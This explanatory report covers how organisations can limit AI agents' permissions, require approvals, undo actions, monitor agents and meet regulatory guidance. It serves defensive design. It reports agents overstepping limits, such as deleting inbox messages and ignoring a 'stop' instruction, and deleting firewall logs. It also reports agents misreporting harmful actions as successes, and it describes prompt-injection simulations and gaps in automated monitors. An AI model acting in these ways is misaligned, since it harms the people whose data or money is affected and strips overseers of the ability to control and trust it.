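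In its developers' tests, SEAgent stopped every attack on two standard benchmarks and completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps applications apart, completed up to 34% fewer. SEAgent's results are good evidence that run-time checks don't have to make an agent useless, but weaker evidence of safety, because its design assumes that tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their task only when an outsider prompts them to. Yang and colleagues found, however, that agents often choose powerful tools without an attacker's influence.

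### Starting small and widening only when needed

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible arrangement, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and may borrow more for a limited time, up to an outer limit set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly. When the time or the budget runs out, the system revokes the extra permissions whether or not the agent cooperates.

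The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. In the main example, this combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something, which is close to Willison's test for data theft. The cost per minute is

s × Σ(h × w), with s = 1/(1 − φ).

Here w is 1 for a right to read, 3 for a right to write and 9 for a right to administer, and the sum runs over everything the agent has borrowed. φ is the share of the forbidden combination's three elements already present in the session. With one element present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third, however much budget is left. h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests.

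Suppose a coding agent has read public comments, which are untrusted input, and now has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second element of the forbidden combination, so borrowing both rights uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes and then borrows write access for another six uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. An agent that borrows both rights for 20 minutes at the start uses 240 units and can change the code for more than three times as long.

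The system also keeps track of what the agent has read. In a simulated attack, a hidden instruction makes the agent borrow access to private code and then try to publish that code. The system blocks the attempt. It also blocks another attempt after the budget has run out and the agent has lost the borrowed access, because the private code may still be in the agent's context.

Parkinson and colleagues chose the settings of this short simulation to illustrate the idea, so its results don't show that a real agent would choose the lower-cost plan. A separate experiment on the 544 tool-choice scenarios partly addresses that question. The researchers added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but enforced nothing. The notes reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant notes about response times did not have this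 effect.

On most models, however, the cost notes mainly delayed the powerful tool until the agent had tried the standard ones. Combining the notes with an instruction to prefer least privilege worked better. In the strongest case, the share of tasks that the agent completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. That is a large gain for a few words, but nearly half of the tasks still had no safe completion, so the notes are no substitute for limits the agent can't ignore.

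### What narrow access costs

Wrong refusals are likely to be the largest drawback. If 23% of the advice firm's tasks lacked a needed permission, as in Noyan's test, that would be 115 requests a day. Granting the missing permissions at one minute each would take an employee nearly two hours. If she had to handle the requests herself at six minutes each, she would need 11.5 hours, more than a third of the roughly 30 hours the agent was saving. The firm's rate should be lower, since address changes are much more alike than the tasks of six departments, but the firm would have to measure it.

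Refusing an agent permission may also change what it does next. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested turned to powerful tools after temporary faults, and they may react differently when told that they lack permission. Even so, a firm that restricts one tool but leaves a broader one available may push its agent towards the broader one.

The checks add little delay. Noyan did not time the models himself, but he cites published figures of 0.6 to 1.0 seconds before Claude Haiku 4.5 starts to answer and tens to hundreds of milliseconds for a model like RoBERTa-large. At one second each, checks on 500 requests a day add about eight minutes. The wait is much longer when a refused agent needs a person and nobody is available.

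Set-up takes more work because somebody has to record which data each tool can reach and what it can change, then keep those records up to date. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. The old rule still permits calls to the tool, although they now disclose more.

A language model can do some of the sorting, but not reliably enough to work alone. Yan built one that assigned 120 tools to categories such as spending or deleting. Under a "never" rule on a category, its sorting let through 14% of the tools that belonged there and wrongly blocked 4% of those that didn't. A person can check every entry for an agent with five kinds of request, but doing so for a general assistant with hundreds of tools is a substantial job.

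Some needs only become clear during the task. Suppose the client's email adds that her husband, also a client, has moved with her. The token covers one record, and nobody could have known from the request type that the agent would need two. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting an agent explore with limited access first and ask for more once it knows what the task requires. The firm could let the agent check whether the two files belong to the same household without opening the husband's, and issue a second token if they do.

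The permissions an agent needs also depend on the method it chooses. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent can prepare a report from approved records on the firm's own systems, or retrieve a larger set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, even though the task can be done without it. A system that grants the minimum permissions for whatever plan the agent proposes would approve it. A better system would first look for an adequate plan within the permissions the agent already has.

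### Harm within the permitted task

Narrow access can't prevent the misuse of a permission that the task requires. Suppose a fraudster breaks into a client's mailbox and writes to the advice firm that the client has moved. The request is open, the client number is correct and the agent changes only the postal address. Every check in the table passes, and the client's next pension statement goes to the fraudster.

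An honest mistake can get through in the same way. If the agent has misread its standing instructions, it will receive a new, valid token for each request and repeat the error 500 times a day. Task-based access still helps because the error can spread only as fast as requests arrive. At that rate, it would take 40 working days to reach 20,000 records, whereas an agent with standing access might reach them in 11 hours.

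Parkinson and colleagues similarly note that their proposal limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but not how much harm it can do in that time. An agent can disclose a file in seconds, well within the shortest lease. A payment permission can cause a loss even if the agent uses it correctly and only once. A token that allows a single transfer of $20,000 to a single account is about as narrow as a payment permission can be, but the money can still be lost if the account number in the request is false.

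## Which actions need a person's approval, and which need a way to undo them?

A person who compares the account number in a payment request with the client's file may catch a false one before the money leaves. But the advice firm can't afford to have someone check everything its agent does, and many of the agent's mistakes would be easy to reverse. The firm has to decide which actions need a person's approval, which can go ahead because staff can undo them, and which the agent may never take.

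### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. An action is reversible if the firm can restore the earlier state at a reasonable cost. The table shows how the advice firm might match its agent's actions to four treatments.

| Treatment | Suitable for | Examples at the advice firm |
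|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Actions that do little harm if wrong | Opening the record behind the request, drafting a reply |
| Run with a delay and an undo | Moderate harm that staff can reverse if they notice in time | Changing an address, archiving a document |
| Wait for approval | Serious harm that is hard or impossible to reverse | Paying money out, sending a client's file to a new recipient |
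| Forbid | Serious harm, where none of the agent's tasks needs the action | Exporting the client list, deleting logs, changing its own permissions |

Anthropic's coding agent works in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files freely. It can also edit files inside the current project, because version control lets the user review the changes. In "auto mode", a second AI model checks riskier actions before they run. Anthropic designed this check never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants the agent to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

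Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the action. Railway, for example, gave users of its API 48 hours to undo a deletion. Reversibility also changes with time. The advice firm can reverse a wrong address change without harm until it posts something to the new address. Holding all post for three days after a change makes the change safer without anyone having to approve it, and a delay like this often takes less work than an approval.

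Irreversible actions may be rare overall. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, and judged only 0.8% irreversible. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. The paper gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, so if one of the four actions in each of the advice firm's requests is a reply to the client, 25% of its agent's actions are irreversible. Most of those replies could do little harm, so requiring approval for every irreversible action would waste a lot of the firm's time.

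### Who decides when the agent must stop?

The Australian Signals Directorate says that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that has misread a task or is following a hidden instruction may also misjudge whether it needs to ask.

Even an agent that recognises a danger may not stop. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks where the harm became clear only when they combined facts from different screens, such as a booking for an MRI scan and a note that the patient has a pacemaker. When asked directly whether to proceed, models that reasoned before answering said to stop on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and only 9–15% of matching harmless ones. Yet in about 50–87% of the harmful runs, depending on the model, the agent wrote down the conflict, confirmed the action anyway and reported success without telling the user about the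 conflict.

Telling an agent to ask first is therefore not enough. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox after she had told it to "confirm before acting", and kept going when she told it to stop. The approval check belongs in the software that passes on the agent's calls, which can refuse to forward a payment until a person approves it.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, major agent platforms now pause before consequential actions and resume only after a recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also let a reviewer change the details of an action, for example to correct a wrong account number instead of rejecting the payment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that shows the exact action that will run instead of the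 agent's description of it, and checks again if the details change after approval.

An agent's own questions are still a useful addition to the required approvals. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The advice firm can let its agent ask for more approvals than the rules require, but not fewer.

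### What approvals cost

The advice firm's 500 daily requests involve four actions each, or 2,000 actions in total. If a person takes 20 seconds to approve each action, the approvals take about 11 hours a day. That is more than the seven and a half hours employees would spend checking finished requests, and over a third of the roughly 30 hours the agent saves. If the firm requires approval only for the riskiest 2% of actions, a person makes 40 decisions a day in about 13 minutes.

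Twenty seconds may be too little for a careful decision. Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or eight seconds each, and let many unrequested actions through. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds when reviewers saw a short description of the action, but 33 to 39 seconds when they also saw the original instructions and the agent's earlier steps. At 33 seconds each, 2,000 approvals a day would take more than 18 hours and 40 would take 22 minutes, so the firm can get careful decisions only if it asks for few approvals.

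An organization could instead check each request once, at the end, but participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) who noticed a mistake at that point typically went back through the agent's whole history to find where it happened. A check at the end is also too late to stop a payment, so it works better for requests whose effects staff can reverse.

### Do people catch dangerous requests?

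People approve nearly everything that coding agents ask to do. Anthropic's engineering post reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Judging that would require knowing how often they refuse the dangerous ones.

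Anthropic tried to measure this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

The result is discouraging, but Anthropic published it while promoting an automated alternative to the prompts. The testers were working on projects that weren't their own, so they had less reason to protect them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

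Other studies found that people did better. Yan's participants refused about 60% of unrequested actions when they decided on every action, and Hossain and colleagues' participants refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest prompt. But participants should have refused 7 of Yan's 18 actions and half of Hossain and colleagues' requests. Anthropic's test is closer to real work in this respect. At the advice firm, perhaps one request in a thousand would be bad, and people probably pay less attention when nearly everything they see is fine.

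People also make some distinction between serious and trivial actions. When Yan's participants had to decide on everything, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport. Fewer allowed the agent to permanently delete an old work timesheet, but 35% still did, even though nobody had asked for that either.

Many users stop looking at approval prompts altogether. In Anthropic's usage data, new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues against rules that require approval for every action. Watching and stepping in may work for software, which people can test before they release it, but it works less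 well for a payment or an email, which the agent may already have sent before anyone interrupts.

Some people stop checking because they are tired or in a hurry, not because they trust the agent. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts didn't explain what the command would do to the files. A firm should therefore be wary of relaxing an approval rule because employees have always approved the action.

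### Making approval more than a formality

If an employee approves whatever appears on her screen, the firm pays for a check that gives it little protection, and it may also believe it is safer than it is. This is a good objection to requiring approval at every step, but a weaker one to requiring fewer, better-designed approvals. The evidence that each of these two changes helps is uneven.

The simplest improvement is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a system that asks five times with one that asks hundreds of times. Asking hundreds of times can produce a worse outcome, because the reviewer is clicking automatically by the time the dangerous request arrives. This result comes from a model, not an experiment with people. But an employee who approved all 2,000 of the advice firm's daily actions would pass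 50 prompts in her first 17 minutes, while one who approved 40 a day would not reach 50 all day.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions, however. In one of Yan's groups, a model screened the 18 actions and sent only ten to participants for approval, including all seven unrequested ones. Those participants approved slightly more of the seven than people who saw all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't rule out that fatigue leads people to approve unrequested actions. But it suggests that people also approve them because they seem useful or harmless.

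Better information probably helps more. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each using one of four displays. In their example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

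| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

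The last display shows explicitly that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. It seems better than the log, but the difference could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving participants more facts. Even with the best display, they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the best display and 7 of 30 with the log.

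A clearer display can also give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an agent's work made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. One possible cause was a column of green ticks, some of which marked requirements the agent had not met. At the advice firm, a prompt for sending a file should state what is in it, who will receive it and whether that person's address is already on the client's record. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action is recoverable, so the prompt could also warn that nobody can recall the file.

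A second reviewer can catch some of what the first misses, which is presumably why Amazon made peer review mandatory after the Kiro outage. If two people each missed 24% of unsafe requests independently, both would miss only about 6%. But they would see the same screen and might make the same mistake, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers who understand the work and don't benefit from the approval, and rotating people between tasks. For example, an adviser who earns a fee when a transfer goes through should not approve it. A second review would double the review time, but for 40 actions a day this adds only 13 minutes.

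Automated checks don't get tired. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The model that checks each action receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

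The check does less well on real mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had approved. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block eight a day at the advice firm.

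Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the check itself works, since only 0.09% succeeded without it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Hossain and colleagues tested another kind of automated check, which tracks where the contents of each file came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, one agent carried out an unsafe action in 5% of runs, down from 43%. This kind of check suits the invoice example, where a person would have to piece together several steps.

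The advice firm could run an automated check on all 2,000 actions and still send the riskiest 40 to a person, whether or not the check flags them. A person who reviewed only the flagged actions would never see the ones the check had missed.

### Controls that work after the action

A delay helps only if someone who would recognise the mistake hears about it in time. If the advice firm emails a client to confirm an address change, a fraudster who controls her mailbox can answer. If it texts the phone number already on file and holds her post for three days, she has a chance to object. The firm must also stop the agent from changing the phone number and the address on the same request, or the text could go to the fraudster.

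Backups need to be out of the agent's reach, so that a credential that can delete the live records can't delete the copies too. The firm also has to test them, since the producers of the Swedish television series didn't discover that their backup had failed until they needed it. Restoring all of last night's copy also erases today's correct work. The firm can avoid this by storing the old value whenever the agent changes a field. If 300 of the day's 500 changes are wrong, staff can reverse those and keep the other 200.

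To do that, staff need a change log that the agent can't edit. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. It also recommends comparing what agents report with what the systems recorded. An agent's own account isn't enough, since some agents in *SEAM* reported success after a harmful action. But the Directorate warns that long, repetitive logs make useful signals hard to find. For each change, the advice firm mainly needs to know who asked for it, which agent acted, what the old and new values were, and who approved it.

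Alerts can limit harm that spreads quickly. The advice firm's agent handles about 63 requests an hour in an eight-hour day, so the firm could pause it automatically after 100 record changes in an hour. An agent making one wrong change every two seconds would reach that limit in under three and a half minutes, leaving the firm 100 records to repair instead of 20,000.

An error that spreads at the normal pace would not trigger the alert, so staff should also check a random sample of finished work. If a misread instruction spoils 10% of requests, a daily sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one spoiled request. If it spoils only 1%, the chance falls to about 18%, and the firm may take a week or more to notice.

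Someone has to be able to stop the agent when something goes wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by cutting the agent's access to the network and to the model behind it. Telling the agent to stop may not work, as the researcher with the inbox found. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists this as a separate type of failure, in which a person notices the problem and tries to intervene but does not regain control. The shutdown should therefore cancel the credentials and cut the connections of the agent and any agents it has started.

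According to Infosecurity Magazine, under the NCSC's earlier guidance organisations should decide before deployment who can stop an agent. That person also needs to be able to stop it without too much disruption to the work. On the figures used so far, the advice firm needs about 50 hours of staff time a day without the agent and 20 with it. If the firm has cut its staff to match, shutting the agent down leaves most of the day's requests unanswered, so a manager may wait for more evidence while the damage grows. A plan for running without the agent, with temporary staff or a list of requests that can wait, makes it easier to stop the agent early.

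### Harms that nobody can undo

None of these controls can reverse the disclosure of a client's record. If the agent sends a file to a stranger, a backup doesn't help, because the firm still has its own copy. The firm can ask the recipient to delete the file, but it can't verify that no copy remains. The client can change a leaked password or bank account number, but she can't change her medical history or make someone forget what she earns.

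Payments are less clear-cut, because a bank can sometimes recover a transfer if the firm reports it quickly, but the money may be gone once the recipient has moved it on. The firm can compensate a client for a lost payment, but it can't make her disclosed information private again. Wrong information can also do lasting harm if a client acts on it. If the agent overstates the value of her pension and she resigns from her job as a result, a correction a week later may come too late.

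Controls on disclosure are useful only if they work before anything leaves the firm. The first is narrow access, because the agent can't send a file it can't open. When a client asks the firm to send her file to a new accountant, the employee who approves the request can first phone her on the number already on record. The agent never needs to send out all 20,000 files, so the firm should block that action outright instead of relying on someone to refuse it.

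## What do security agencies, regulators and the law require?

If the advice firm's agent discloses a client's record, the firm can't take it back and may have to explain to the client and a regulator why the agent was able to send it. Most of the law for judging that explanation is older than AI agents and doesn't mention them.

The official documents that discuss agents in detail come mainly from national security agencies. They are advice, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal. They can still matter in a legal dispute, because data-protection law requires a firm's precautions to suit the risk, and a regulator may use official advice to judge what a careful firm would have done.

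### The joint guidance of May 2026

The fullest advice is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on 1 May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the UK. The agencies wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, and they sort the risks of agents into five classes.

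| Class of risk | What goes wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs, or someone takes over its identity | The procurement agent that could both change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system around the agent is insecure from the start | A support agent that relies on permission checks made when it started up |
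| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, or obeys a malicious request | The patching agent that also deletes firewall logs |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents that pass vague subtasks around until the system is overloaded, then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents that jointly approve a wrong payment and leave fragmented logs |

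The support agent, which sorts customers' requests and looks up their accounts, is the one most like the advice firm's. The organisation connects an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and gives it broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps using its old authorisation decisions, so the attacker can call account functions that should require a fresh check each time, and then reach the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance's remedy is to verify identity and permission at every request.

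The agencies' strictest advice is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping a low-value process may be safer. For example, the advice firm could let clients change their own addresses through an online form.

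### Only low-risk tasks, or low-risk tasks first?

The guidance does not consistently limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, since it also includes controls that an organisation keeping to that limit would have little need for. Under the guidance, organisations should require a person's approval for system resets and the deletion of critical records, and high-stakes actions should also need the agreement of several agents. It also recommends temporary credentials for privileged actions and separate domains for high-risk agents.

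Some of these controls make sense as a way to keep agents within low-risk work. The agencies want to prevent an agent approved for simple tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself, and an agent that tidies old files may well try to delete a critical one. But this doesn't explain why the guidance also recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, or why its conclusion tells organisations to *begin* with low-risk tasks. The advice firm's agent could eventually handle a withdrawal if low-risk work is only the starting point, but not if agents may never go beyond it.

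Later advice from the same agencies fits the second reading better. In July 2026 the Directorate published guidance on using agents in cyber defence, where an agent may see an organisation's most sensitive logs and change the systems that protect it. According to Sibenco's commentary on the Directorate's advice, the guidance recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy as confidence grows. It allows sensitive or irreversible actions only with human approval.

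There is still a good case for keeping agents away from sensitive work. The agencies say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, and that agents may change their behaviour during a test. Incident reports don't give a failure rate either, and people who approve an agent's actions miss many of the bad ones. If nobody can measure the risk and the firm can't undo the harm, the strict rule is a reasonable default. It is also simple enough for a small office without a security specialist.

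But almost all the work at some firms is sensitive. At a medical practice, an accountant's office or the advice firm, even the narrowest useful permission, to read only the record needed for an open request, exposes confidential information. Taken literally, the rule would limit the agent to tasks such as booking meeting rooms. A firm that bans agents from its real work may also find employees connecting their own, as somebody at Vercel did, though nobody seems to have measured how often bans have this effect.

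The guidance doesn't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", and a task can be one without the other. Changing an address involves a confidential record, but the risk is fairly small if the agent has a ten-minute token for that record only and outgoing post is delayed. Booking a gym class seems both low-risk and non-sensitive, yet the assistant in the Australian case removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in its notice about that case, again tells individuals to keep to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but it also wants a person to review and approve the agent's actions, particularly those involving other people or outside services.

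The rule on access is therefore more practical than the rule on tasks, because any firm can refuse to give an agent broad access, even a firm whose files are all confidential. The rule on tasks is more useful as a burden of proof, so that a firm keeps an agent out of sensitive work until it can show how it has limited the possible harm. Showing this can be difficult. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC has a framework for ranking defensive actions by risk, in which the safest are often those that only advise a person. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that proving that a "low risk" action really is low risk needs more research.

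### The British and Australian advice of August 2026

The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents took unsanctioned actions. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the advice is mainly for organisations building environments for highly autonomous agents. Unlike the joint guidance, it starts with how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk the organisation will accept. The NCSC recognises that some agents will work in live systems with little or no human intervention, and asks for stronger safeguards as the stakes rise.

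Several of its recommendations go beyond what the joint guidance says:

- **Write down the boundaries.** The organisation should record what is inside and outside the agent's task, including red lines it must never cross. On long tasks it may have to repeat critical instructions, because the software can drop them when it compresses earlier text to save space.
- **Run every agent in a sandbox.** A sandbox is a closed environment that controls what the agent can reach. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from no limits at all to no outside connection and a model that runs on the organisation's own machines.
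- **Start in office hours.** The agent should work at night and at weekends only after the controls have proved effective while people were around to watch.
- **Make the agent easy to trace.** If it contacts other organisations' systems, they should be able to tell whose it is.

The advice firm can adopt most of this cheaply, since its agent needs to connect to only a few known systems. Monitoring the agent will probably cost more. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, calls monitoring an agent as closely as a human user "the part nobody budgets for". The cost is real, although Parikh has an interest in saying so because his company develops agents with such controls.

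The NCSC said that formal guidance would eventually replace this advice, but that doesn't appear to have happened by late November 2026. In the middle of that month, Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* still described the August document as interim guidance. The NCSC published new advice on 24 November, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* shows that it covers a different problem, defending against attackers who use agents.

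The Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) guidance for boards, published on 5 August with the Australian Institute of Company Directors, covers a firm's own agents in less detail. Most of it concerns attackers who use AI to find and combine weaknesses. But one of its short-term priorities is to give staff and services, "including AI agents", only the minimum access their duties require. It also tells boards to oversee regular searches of code, configuration files and shared folders for unsecured keys. Such a search might have found the token that PocketOS's agent used to delete the company's database.

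### Client records under the GDPR

If the advice firm has clients in the European Union and is therefore subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it has binding legal duties when it handles their records. Under the GDPR, the firm is the controller because it decides why and how to use the clients' data. Its duties are the same whether an employee, an ordinary program or an agent opens the file.

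Data minimisation means that the firm may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose. Article 25 extends this to default settings, including how accessible the data is. The agent opens 500 records a day but has permission to read all 20,000. The firm would have to explain why an address change requires access to the other 19,500, even if it argues that the agent processes only the records it opens.

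Regulators have acted on excessive access before. In 2018 Portugal's data protection authority fined a hospital in Barreiro €400,000, partly because its systems had 985 accounts with a doctor's access while it employed only 296 doctors. The hospital said it would contest the fine. The accounts belonged to people rather than AI agents, but the authority objected to the access itself, not only to how it was used.

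Purpose limitation means that the firm collects data for stated purposes and may not use it for incompatible ones. An employee's job usually makes the purpose clear, but an agent works out its own steps and may read whatever looks useful. If a client gave health details to arrange life insurance, an agent that reads them while answering a question about fees has used them for something else. An agent that keeps notes from one request could also use them in an unrelated one. Separate permissions for contact details, finances and health would help with both data minimisation and purpose limitation.

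Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and their cost, but doesn't prescribe particular controls. The advice firm therefore doesn't have to follow every recommendation of the six agencies, but it would need a good reason to leave its agent's computer with a non-expiring key to every record when cheap alternatives exist.

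A data breach includes the accidental loss or alteration of personal data as well as leaks, so an agent can cause one by deleting client files or putting the wrong address in a file. The firm must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to clients is high, the firm must tell them too.

Those 72 hours are very short if the firm can't tell which records its agent opened. A data theft in August 2026 shows the difficulty, though no agent was involved. An intruder got into Beacon, whose software more than 1,000 charities and other organisations use to manage their supporters' details. The accountancy body ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that Beacon thought it unlikely that it could ever identify exactly what he had accessed, and told customers to assume he had downloaded everything. Beacon held two recognised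 security certificates, so a certificate from an agent's vendor gives some reassurance, but the firm still needs to know what the vendor can reach.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Refusing a loan would usually count as such a decision, but changing an address would not. The EU's data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be meaningful, not token. Having an employee approve whatever appears on her screen may therefore not satisfy the law, and it may also let mistakes through.

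### The minimum-necessary rule in US health care

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers most health providers and insurers, and the companies that handle patient information for them. They must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only the minimum information necessary for the purpose. A provider must identify which groups of workers need access to which kinds of information, and it may not use a patient's entire medical record without a specific justification. An agent that books appointments would normally need a name, contact details and the type of visit, but not years of clinical notes.

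The rule doesn't apply when a provider discloses records to another provider for treatment, or when patients ask for their own records. So an agent that sends a scan to a specialist is under a looser limit than one that sends a bill to an insurer. The treatment exception covers only disclosures and requests, so hospitals still need to limit who can open which records internally.

HIPAA's security rule fits AI agents well because it requires systems to admit only "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights. It also requires a unique identifier for each user and a way to record activity in systems that hold patient data. An agent using a nurse's login would undermine both requirements. If an outside company runs the agent and handles patient data, the hospital needs a contract that limits what the company may do with the data.

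### What financial regulators expect

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokerage firms in the United States, discusses AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. It warns that agents may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority the user intended, or disclose sensitive data, and that an agent's many steps can make its results hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where a person should oversee it, and how to track and restrict its actions.

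FINRA says its report, including these suggestions, creates no new obligations. But its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, including the duties to supervise the business and keep records. The duty to supervise still applies when no employee made the trade.

European law is more specific about access. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and many investment firms must limit access to what legitimate and approved functions require. Its detailed rules discourage shared accounts and require firms to apply least privilege and avoid combinations of rights that someone could use to get around controls. The rule on combinations is especially relevant to the procurement agent. Some small firms are exempt or follow a simpler version, so the advice firm would have to check which rules apply to it.

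The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has said that it does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on its existing ones. Under these, a senior manager can be personally accountable for failing to take reasonable steps in their area of responsibility. If the advice firm were British, one of its senior managers would therefore have a strong personal reason to ask what the agent can access.

### New laws and their dates

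The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, but most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

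Once the duties apply, an organisation that uses a high-risk system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. But the Act classifies a system mainly by its use, not its permissions. An agent that scores loan applications from a single form may count as high-risk, while one that can read all 20,000 of the advice firm's records and send email may not. The GDPR would apply to both agents, but a dangerous agent could still fall outside the Act's high-risk rules.

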